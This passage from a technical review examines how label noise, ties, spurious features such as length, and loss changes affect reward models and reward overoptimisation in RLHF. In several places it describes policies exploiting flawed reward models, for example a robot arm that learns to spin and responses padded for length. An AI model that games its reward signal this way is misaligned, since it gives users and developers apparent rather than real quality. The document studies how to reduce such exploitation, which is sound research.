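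The perfect labels are partly responsible. Suppose instead that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with quality as the true reward. They then choose the worse response in 12% of these pairs, equally often whether it is longer or shorter. Once the reward model predicts the better response with 88% confidence, length adds nothing, and with unlimited data the loss is lowest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. This supports the case against clean labels, but only under demanding conditions. The errors must depend only on the quality gap, not on distractor features, and the reward model must observe quality accurately.

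The large quality gap in easy pairs does not cause the reliance on length. With a gap of 2, the first training step raises the length weight only 0.4 times as much as the quality weight. If the gap were 0.5 and the better response were still longer 90% of the time, that ratio would be 1.6. Hard pairs therefore protect against a cue only if the cue is less reliable in them than in easy pairs.

### What more data cannot fix

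Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a general account of this problem. They separate causal features, which determine quality, from spurious ones, and study DPO in a model that adds up weighted features. Approximating the loss for small predicted gaps gives them an explicit solution. With one causal feature *c* and one spurious feature *s*, the spurious weight is

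$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Here μ is the average difference between the preferred and the rejected response in a feature, and Σ is the average product of two such differences. The first term in the numerator, which they call mean spurious bias, arises because preferred responses are longer on average. The second, correlation leakage, arises when differences in length and quality vary together. The model then gives length some of the weight that belongs to quality, even if preferred responses aren't longer on average. Neither term depends on the number of pairs or requires a wrong label.

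Under the theorem, the spurious weight is only "generically" nonzero, because the two terms can cancel. They cancel in the example above (4 × 0.8 − 1.6 × 2 = 0), where the length weight comes entirely from the part of the loss that the approximation leaves out. They also cancel if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and consider only causal features. The approximation requires predicted gaps well below 1, and training on clean, easy pairs soon pushes them higher. The formula therefore describes the first stage of training on such data better than it describes the final model.

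Weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the feature's correlation with quality holds. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into a part that shrinks as the training set grows and a part that comes from a change in the correlation and doesn't shrink with more data. With reward models, the policy can change the correlation by making answers longer without making them better.

They tested this on a small neural network whose inputs were causal and spurious features mixed by a fixed random network. Its accuracy on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. But the set-up strongly favoured the shortcut. The main spurious feature tracked hidden quality with a coefficient of 6 and noise of 0.15, while the causal features had noise of 1.0. Relying on the shortcut was a sensible way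 to predict the labels, which came from a Bradley-Terry model and so were not all clean. The experiment shows a second reason a model may give weight to a spurious feature, which is that the feature compensates for noisy information about quality. This is probably common in language, where length is much easier to detect than correctness.

In another experiment, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels, always labelling the more useful hotel as better. Usefulness depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In these pairs, irrelevant details such as street number, building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with usefulness. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant details were uncorrelated with usefulness, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

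### Reliance on shortcuts changes during training

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data also rely on surface cues. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. It ranked 91.3% of the benchmark's easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of its hard pairs, in which style favours the worse response. An accuracy below 50% means the model usually preferred the response that style favoured.

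To reduce this, they wrote rules that remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the preferred response while keeping its content. If the edit changes the predicted gap a lot, or reverses the ranking, the reward model is relying on those features, and the pair counts for less in the loss. The benefit depended heavily on when they measured this reliance.

| When reliance was measured | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, overall |
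|---|---|---|
| Never (standard training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Occasionally during training | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Continually | 50.0% | 73.1% |

A measurement made before training was bound to be poor, since the model had not yet learned to score responses. But a single measurement after the warm-up still led to lower accuracy than no reweighting. The pairs that the model judges by surface cues evidently change enough during training to make a fixed list harmful. A developer therefore cannot identify the dangerous easy pairs from the data alone. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so their results show less reliance on shortcuts but not how much optimisation the models can withstand.

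### Ties labelled in both orders

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to choose the winner of each at random. The loss function stays the same. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is lowest when the predicted gap is zero. Because the two responses are equally good, any gap between them must come from spurious features. Training on ties therefore shrinks the spurious weights without pushing directly on the causal ones.

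In their approximation, the size of the effect depends on the share *t* of ties in the training data and on how much the spurious features vary within ties. If that variation, measured as the average squared difference, is *k* times what it is in ordinary pairs, ties multiply the spurious weight by at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+kt}.$$

With 30% ties and *k* = 5, the spurious weight falls to about a third. The bound assumes the ties do not worsen the leakage.

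In the neural-network experiment, using ties for a quarter of the training pairs raised accuracy on reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70% without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs. The ties made little difference in small training sets, where random estimation error dominated. In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues used ties equivalent to 30% of the training data and compared two kinds of tie.

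| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties saw more pairs, which could explain some of the improvement. But there were equal numbers of the two kinds of tie, and they gave quite different results, so the contrast in irrelevant details mattered. The ties were near-ties rather than exact ones. A training set with only 10% of them raised accuracy on reversed correlations by 11.4 points.

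Most of this work concerns DPO, but the algebra also holds exactly for a linear reward model, whose loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference policy. The small neural network was in effect a reward model too, since it learned from pairs and gave each input a single score. Moya and colleagues also combined a linear reward model for five items with a policy that always chose the highest-scoring item. With ties, the policy lost less true value when the spurious correlation disappeared or was reversed. However, the spurious feature in that data always varied together with one of the causal features, so the ordinary comparisons could not have distinguished the two.

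None of these experiments compared gold with proxy reward at increasing levels of optimisation. They give good reason to expect that ties change what a reward model learns, but only indirect reason to expect that ties would make gold reward fall later or less.

### Choosing which ties to add

Ties lengthen training, and many of them have little effect. If the model already gives both responses the same score, the loss on the tie is at its minimum and there is nothing to correct. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how much each tie reduces reliance on spurious features. For a tie with predicted gap Δ and a difference *d* in spurious features, the average gradient is

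$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right) d.$$

The push is zero when the gap Δ is 0 and levels off when the gap is large. Its effect on the final model also depends on how the model's other weights readjust. Each tie's influence score accounts for this readjustment, and choosing the ties with the highest scores is best as long as their total weight in training is small.

Computing influence requires gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. A rule that takes much less computation is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score all candidate ties, and keep those with the largest predicted gaps in either direction. If the spurious differences are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, this is the best rule that uses only the predicted gaps. Under these conditions, training on a tie with a larger gap changes the model more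 and, on average, in a better direction.

In linear models, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 chosen at random. In a neural reward model, 500 selected ties gave higher accuracy on reversed correlations than 1,500 random ones. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a version of the hotel task and on a task in which safe answers usually contained more emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy under reversed correlations was as follows.

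| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest predicted gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The influence scores, which take more compute, did no better than the simple rule on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

Selection reduces the number of ties in the final training run, but it adds an initial run to produce the scores, and someone still has to build the pool of candidates. Selection could also go wrong if human judges assembled the pool. Some supposed ties would really differ in quality, and a good reward model would give those pairs a large predicted gap. Selection would then favour these false ties and weaken what the model had learned about quality. The experiments largely avoided this risk because the researchers made the ties by changing only irrelevant features of a response.

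### Ties between good videos

The most direct evidence on optimisation comes from video generation. For *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged single videos as pass or fail, for example on whether bodies looked deformed. They agreed 77% of the time on these judgements and 55% of the time when comparing two videos. *SoliReward* then pairs passing videos with failing ones, even when the videos come from different prompts. This deliberately makes the preference pairs cleaner, and probably easier too, since it leaves out comparisons between two videos that both pass.

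Such pairs don't limit how far apart two passing videos can score. If one has a feature that is common among passing videos, the reward model can score it far above the rest, and a policy will then move towards videos like it. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of two passing videos with a target probability of one half, which gives the same loss as labelling a tie in both orders. They didn't tie failing videos to each other, because one may be much worse than another.

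They used the resulting reward models to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with a form of GRPO, then evaluated it with one automated measure of how realistic the people look and another of motion quality.

| Training of the generator | Reward-model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Reward model trained on pass-fail pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
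| Reward model also trained on ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate, yet the one trained with ties produced a clearly better generator. This would make sense if the ties mainly corrected scores at the top of the range. Lian and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring videos in each group received smaller advantages when the reward model was trained with ties. GRPO cancels uniform shrinking of the scores, so the ties must have changed how far the top videos scored above the others.

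Another variant added a loss that trains the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail. Accuracy stayed at 78.3%, but the average gap between the scores of passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and motion quality after reinforcement learning was only 0.115. The paper concludes that a reward model needs a large gap. But GRPO rescales the scores, so the classification loss seems more likely to have hurt motion quality by blurring finer distinctions between videos.

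Lian and colleagues report the results of training but no curves of gold against proxy reward, so the improvement could reflect faster learning, less exploitation, or both. Their ties treat an excellent video and a barely acceptable one as equal, which weakens the incentive to improve a video that already passes.

### When near-equal pairs help and when they harm

Near-equal pairs can also teach a reward model the cues that ties remove. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a reward model continues to learn from a policy's responses. One simple method takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains on them as an ordinary preference pair. In the paper's example, two responses name the topic of a passage as "Color cinematography" (scored 7.47) and "Color motion-picture photography" (7.72). Both are correct, so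 when training widens the gap between their scores, the model can only learn to prefer one wording over the other.

The paper's own method, SAVE, compares each response with the model's predicted average score for the prompt, which is 5.38 here. Both answers score above that, so both count as good. The loss for the good group is lowest when all its responses score the same, so SAVE in effect treats them as ties. With the stronger of two policies, SAVE raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while the simple method reached 76.1%.

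The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for it is limited. Wang and colleagues give one worked example and do not test how often forced winners occur or which cues reward models learn from them. The simple method also raised accuracy from 80.0% to 81.4% on RM-Bench, which is designed to detect reliance on style. Its largest drop was on JudgeBench, from 69.2% to 67.7%. SAVE differs from the simple method in several ways, such as filtering ambiguous responses, so its advantage may not come entirely from how it treats equally good answers.

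The two-feature model shows how much the labels on near-equal pairs matter. The table starts from the same easy pairs, in which the better response is usually longer, and adds an equal number of other pairs whose responses also differ by one unit of length. The table gives the weight on length when the weight on quality reaches 1, 2 and 3.

| Training pairs | Quality weight 1 | Quality weight 2 | Quality weight 3 |
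|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| With clean hard pairs (quality gap 0.5), the better response longer in half | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| With ties labelled in both orders | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| With ties in which the longer response always wins | 1.27 | 2.64 | 3.6 |

Correctly labelled hard pairs are nearly as effective as ties here, and they also teach the model about quality. But they are difficult to label correctly. An annotator who can barely see a difference in quality may well choose the longer or more confident answer, which makes the data more like the last row. If the annotator can declare a tie instead, the pair becomes useful.

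Arbitrary winners can be harmless. Tie training picks them at random, and random choices average out over many pairs because they are unrelated to any feature of the responses. But a systematic tie-breaker, such as an annotator's taste or the reward model's current scores, repeatedly rewards the same features. Even random winners can be a problem in a small dataset, where a large network may memorise individual outcomes. Including every tie in both orders avoids this because the two labels cancel exactly on each pair.

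## Random label errors: effects on accuracy, confidence and optimised quality

Random labels on ties do little harm. Random errors on pairs that differ in quality contradict correct labels, so they weaken what the reward model learns about quality. They also keep the gaps between predicted rewards small, which is why some errors are useful according to the argument against clean data.

### What random flips do to the scores

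Suppose people would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a fault in the data collection then reverses each label with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label favours A either because people preferred A and the label survived, or because they preferred B and the fault reversed it. The observed probability is therefore

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

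Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies every preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below 50%, a response A that was preferred more than half the time still is after flipping.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a flip rate of 25% in its experiments. At that rate, agreement on two responses with a true gap of 3 falls from 95% to 73%, and the reward model predicts a gap of 0.98. For a true gap of 0.5, agreement falls from 62% to 56%, and the predicted gap is 0.25. The responses keep their order, but the gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. Small gaps roughly halve, while no predicted gap can exceed log 3, about 1.1. True gaps of 3 and 6 become 0.98 and 1.09, so the reward model can hardly distinguish them.

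*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that, for many purposes, a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order. It proves that a model trained to agree with noisy labels as often as possible will, with high probability, also agree with the true order, even if the probabilities it implies are wrong.

### Disagreement as information about distance

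Some disagreement between labels is useful because it shows how far apart the responses' rewards are. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and another three have 0, 4 and 5. Error-free comparisons give the same labels in both cases, because they reveal only the order. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the middle response beats the worst one 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. The log-odds of these win rates recover the reward differences of 1 and 4.

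Label flips that are equally likely for every pair carry no such information. The table shows the gap predicted under each labelling method, given unlimited data and a model that can fit each gap separately.

| How the labels arise | True gap 0.5 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The better response always wins | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| The better response always wins, then 25% of labels flip | 1.10 | 1.10 |
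| Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, then 25% of labels flip | 0.25 | 0.98 |

Flipping a quarter of perfect labels therefore stops the unlimited growth but makes a trivial difference look as large as an important one. Only Bradley-Terry labels produce differences of the right size. Replacing perfect labels with Bradley-Terry ones adds both errors and information about the size of differences, so an experiment that does this can't isolate the effect of errors.

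Error-free labels can indirectly reveal how far apart responses are in reward if each response is compared with many others. If rewards are normally distributed, for example, a response that beats 84% of a policy's other responses is about one standard deviation above the mean. Without some assumption about the distribution, the comparisons give only a ranking, which is enough for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

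### When the order does not survive

The result about order requires enough labels to average out the errors. For a true gap of 0.5, about 40 independent Bradley-Terry labels give a 95% chance that the majority favours the better response. If 25% of the labels are flipped, it takes about 180. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is 4 times as many labels at a flip rate of 25%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

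Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for DPO and similar methods. They assumed that the model's internal representations of the two classes of example cluster around different directions, and they analysed training that stops after a limited number of steps. With well-separated clusters and $N$ examples, the share of new pairs that the model misranks stays near zero until the flip rate comes within about

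$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

of 50%, up to a constant that depends on how concentrated the clusters are. When the data are less well separated, the model needs many more examples to tolerate the same noise. The theorem concerns accuracy on data like the training data, so it doesn't rule out exploitation by a policy that produces something different.

When labels are flipped at random, a reward model can misorder two responses that no annotator compared directly, even with unlimited data. Suppose A is 6 better than C, while B is 2.5 better than D, which is 2.5 better than C, so A is truly better than B. With 25% of labels flipped, the predicted gap between A and C is 1.09, while the gaps between B and D and between D and C are 0.91 each, or 1.81 in total. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. Flipping compresses the large gaps of easy pairs more than it compresses smaller gaps, so the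 fitted gaps no longer add up as the true ones do.

The calculation so far also assumes one error rate for all pairs, but it still holds for some kinds of variation. For example, annotators may err more often when the better response comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that error rates that differ between the two possible labels are equivalent to a single uniform rate, because swapping the responses also swaps the label. If the order is random, and annotators err on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, the effect is the same as a uniform 20% error rate.

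Annotators' errors are concentrated on hard pairs, where the two responses differ less in reward, so each error does less damage. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a reward gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model would mislabel 21% of the pairs, and 89% of those errors would be on the hard pairs. Always choosing the response labelled as better would lose an average of 0.17 reward per pair, compared with 0.37 if the same share of labels were flipped uniformly at random. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the expected damage.

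Errors on hard pairs become dangerous when they consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose annotators who can barely see a difference choose the longer response 60% of the time, even when it is slightly worse. Most labels for those pairs are then wrong, and because the reward model can recognise this type of pair, more data make it more confident in the wrong order. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes a similar point by splitting each example's expected loss into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, weighted by that example's error rate. Where the error rate is high, the wrong labels dominate training.

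### How accuracy and confidence respond in practice

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. Accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

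| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 89% | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback | 95% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| LMSYS | 95% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| SafeRLHF | 93% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model that fell from 70% accuracy to 55% would keep 79% of its accuracy but lose three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the results are still good when compared with guessing, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model may have learned little from the noisy version of HH-RLHF.

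Errors already present in the data could explain why flipping labels did more damage on HH-RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used a tool that flags implausible labels to estimate error rates of 39% in HH-RLHF and 6% in UltraFeedback. Randomly flipping another 30% of labels would raise these to about 46% and 32%, since two rounds of flipping multiply the factors 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate from each round. The estimates are rough because such a tool can't distinguish mistakes from close calls, but they fit Shen and colleagues' results. Predicted probabilities moved towards one half as they flipped more labels, and did so faster for HH-RLHF than for most of the other datasets.

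Newer work, except for *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, finds similar tolerance of random label errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgements instead of simple choices. Their average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random.

Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between a reward model's confidence and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The reward model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and flipping labels reduced that overconfidence, as the formula predicts. This supports the claim that cleaner labels produce more confident reward models.

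Lower confidence doesn't show that flipping labels makes a reward model safer to optimise. Dividing all the scores by a constant greater than one would also lower confidence, without adding a wrong label or changing the ranking. Shen and colleagues trained no policy, so their results don't show whether the lower confidence helps when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

### Policies trained on noisier labels

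In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect on policies directly. They sampled pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter model, labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and added a chosen amount of noise to the labels. They trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO and counted how often the gold model preferred the trained model's responses to those from before training. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

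Win rates fell as noise rose in both tasks. Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45% but did harm at 50%, where the labels are random. The losses steepen because the same increase in noise multiplies the number of labels needed by more when the flip rate is already high. For close pairs, raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% is like discarding 44% of the data, while raising it from 35% to 45% is like discarding 89%.

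The policies did best with the fewest errors, which counts against the idea that errors protect the policy. DPO should benefit most from such protection, because error-free labels remove the limit on its predicted gaps and so make its KL penalty ineffective. A fairly high KL coefficient of 0.5 and limited training may have kept this problem from appearing. The experiment also reports only the quality of finished policies, so it can't show whether longer training on clean labels would have led to a steeper decline.

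Gao, Alon and Metzler compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, and found no significant difference at equal flip rates. That seems to contradict the calculation in which uniform flips reduce reward by twice as much. Win rates may hide the difference, because they count narrow and decisive wins equally. To reach high flip rates, the researchers also had to make the other two kinds of noise strong enough to affect easier pairs.

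The type of noise did affect whether filtering helped. The filter kept only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80% confident, which discarded more than half the data. This improved the policy when errors depended on difficulty, because the discarded pairs contained most of the errors. It didn't help with uniform flips, which were just as common in the remaining pairs. The remaining pairs had larger quality gaps in both cases, so easier pairs without cleaner labels brought no benefit here.

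Label noise also lowered optimised quality when the reward model was explicit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter proxy reward models. Policies trained against these proxies reached lower gold reward than policies trained against proxies without the added noise, for every reinforcement learning algorithm tested.

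*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closer to measuring exploitability because it followed policies as optimisation increased. It trained reward models on labels from three sources: human annotators, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with added random flips, and a single GPT-4 prompt that gave consistent answers. Individual human labels differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while GPT-4's did so 10% of the time. With human labels and noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell as proxy reward increased. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, they did not fall within the range tested. Random flips without the pool of annotators also seemed to produce overoptimisation, but less than the two combined.

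This is the opposite of what the case against clean labels predicts. However, the same kind of judge labelled each policy's training data and evaluated the policy, so errors that GPT-4 makes consistently would not have shown up. A second comparison measured how often human judges preferred each policy to an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 44% |
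| Simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human annotators | 55% |

The consistent labels still beat the noisy simulated ones, which brought no improvement. But the human labels gave the best policy, even though they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. Noisy labels that reflect what people want can evidently be more useful than consistent labels that apply a slightly wrong standard.

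### Noise combined with distractor features

Random errors can also increase a reward model's reliance on irrelevant features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward is known exactly. They trained small neural networks on comparisons of recorded behaviour, then optimised a new policy against each learned reward.

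Error-free labels did not prevent exploitation. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, a reward model with 97% test accuracy produced a policy that succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm learned to spin very fast, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. The reward model scored this spinning higher than successful reaching.

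When Tien and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, fewer than 3% were wrong, and test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Yet the resulting policies performed far worse. The drop in performance was largest when the reward model could also observe distractor features such as joint angles, which have no bearing on the true reward.

In a task where a robot feeds a patient, the researchers measured the distance between the learned reward and the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent.

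| Labels | Distance on the training behaviour | Distance on the optimised policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was more accurate on the training data, possibly because Bradley-Terry labels carry information about distances, but less accurate where the policy ended up. With distractors present, the policy also moved much further from the training data. The estimated divergence between the training behaviour and the policy's behaviour was 13.2 with noisy labels and 4.7 with error-free ones. Without distractors, the figures were 8.0 and 7.0.

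One likely mechanism is that a flexible model fits some wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features. That weight barely affects performance on the training data, but the optimiser can exploit it. The pattern did not hold in the reaching task with the largest dataset, where the policy trained on noisy labels stayed slightly closer to the training behaviour. The networks were also tiny compared with language models and were trained from scratch, which may have made them rely more on accidental correlations.

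### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Aouad and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels more carefully than any of these studies. They trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on both versions of their 300,000 labelled pairs. One version had error-free labels, like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and the other had labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The initial weights, the order of the pairs and the test responses were identical. About a third of the labels differ between the versions, so a reward model that copied the gold model perfectly would match only 66.4% of the noisy labels.

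Their aim was to find out how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can buy. They began with a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $s$. Each prompt makes a share $q$ of all responses suitable, and the starting policy picks among them without regard to quality. If training uses $M$ comparisons and the optimised policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, its average gain in gold reward is at most

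$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Both parts of the bound follow from the fact that the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by roughly $s\sqrt{2\log n}$. A divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses, which gives $\sqrt{2K}$. For the other part, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2qM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so on average the policy can't do better than the best of these.

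When data are the limiting factor, the gain therefore grows very slowly, with the square root of log *M*. Increasing *M* from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The formula also suggests that the divergence should grow roughly as log *M* during optimisation, because the comparisons provide no further information about which responses are better once the policy moves beyond that.

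The upper bound is the same for clean and noisy labels, because its derivation only counts the responses that appear in the data. Knowing all their rewards exactly would not raise it. Equal upper bounds therefore don't mean that noisy labels are as good as clean ones.

Aouad and colleagues proved a lower bound on reward by constructing a dataset of $M$ comparisons, in which about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses are each compared once with every other. Error-free labels then give the complete ranking. With noisy labels, they pick the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. As the number of responses grows, each share averages over more comparisons, and the reward lost to errors tends to zero. Reward eventually shows the same square-root-of-log growth with both kinds of label, but the guarantee for noisy labels on a finite dataset has a smaller constant, which depends on the amount of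 noise relative to the spread of rewards.

If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the proof's estimate of the loss from errors drops below one standard deviation only at around $10^{70}$ comparisons. The real loss is surely far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show how small it is at 300,000 comparisons. The experiment's dataset also differs from the one in the proof because each response appears in exactly one pair, so a reward model can average out errors only by generalising across different responses.

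The experiment tested whether real reward models follow the predicted growth. For each dataset size, the researchers found the highest gold reward reached under best-of-N. They repeated this with tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The table shows the fraction of the variation in these peaks explained by a linear fit against $\sqrt{\log M}$.

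| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6B | Bradley-Terry | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7B | Error-free | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7B | Bradley-Terry | 96.3% | 95.3% |

The law holds well in both conditions, though slightly less well with noise. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more comparisons for the errors in noisy labels to average out. But the fit doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality. Each line has its own slope and starting height, so noisy labels could have halved every gain and still produced the same percentages.

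Aouad and colleagues also plot gold and proxy reward against N for both sets of labels at four dataset sizes. They focus on how the peak grows with more data. They don't quantify whether clean labels make gold reward peak higher or later, or fall more steeply afterwards, the differences that would show a change in exploitability.

If noise acts like a reduction in the number of comparisons, their theory suggests that clean labels would give a slightly higher peak at a slightly greater divergence. Uniform flips at 25% would be like having a quarter of the data, which at 300,000 comparisons lowers the square root of log *M* by about 6%. Because the square root of log *M* changes so slowly with *M*, even a large amount of noise might change the best achievable quality very little.

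The theory can't predict the fall after the peak. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given all the data. Expected gold reward therefore equals expected proxy reward under any policy, so stronger optimisation of the proxy never lowers expected gold reward. A network trained with the logistic loss on error-free labels has no such guarantee, because it can be overconfident or rely on misleading cues.

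The experiment also did not train a policy. Both optimisers chose among 8,192 responses that the starting model had already generated for each prompt, which limits best-of-N to a divergence of about 8 by the usual formula. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting model would almost never generate, such as extreme padding. The spinning robot arm got its high scores from similar behaviour, far outside the training data. Clean and noisy labels could therefore give similar results on a fixed pool of responses but different results once a policy learns to produce responses outside it.

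## Label smoothing, soft labels and margin terms

Random label errors keep the predicted gap small, but they also train the reward model to score some worse responses higher. A developer can limit the gap without corrupting labels by changing the training loss, though other changes to the loss widen it.

### How each change moves the predicted gap

Label smoothing makes every label slightly uncertain. Training treats the preferred response as better with probability $1-s$ instead of 1, so the loss on a pair becomes

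$$-(1-s)\log\sigma(\Delta) - s\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is lowest at a predicted gap of $\log((1-s)/s)$, which is 2.20 for s = 0.1 and 2.94 for s = 0.05. Widening the gap further raises the loss, so the gap no longer grows without limit on perfectly clean labels. On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping a share *s* of the labels at random, but it adds no wrong labels for the network to memorise.

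Noise-corrected losses work in the opposite direction. One example is robust DPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan proposed in 2024. As *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* describes it, the method uses a known flip rate ε to build an unbiased loss from noisy labels, one that equals the clean loss on average. For the logistic loss, this correction simplifies to

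$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

The extra term rewards wide gaps by just enough to undo the shrinkage that flips cause. In the earlier example with 25% of Bradley-Terry labels flipped, it restores a predicted gap of 0.98 to the true gap of 3. But if the labels were perfectly consistent before the flips, the correction also lets the gaps grow without limit again. It is riskier still when each pair has a single label that the network can memorise, because the push on a pair no longer fades to zero as the gap widens. It never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%. Gaps on memorised pairs then grow steadily, even where the label is wrong.

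A margin term *m* also widens the gap, by changing the loss to

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

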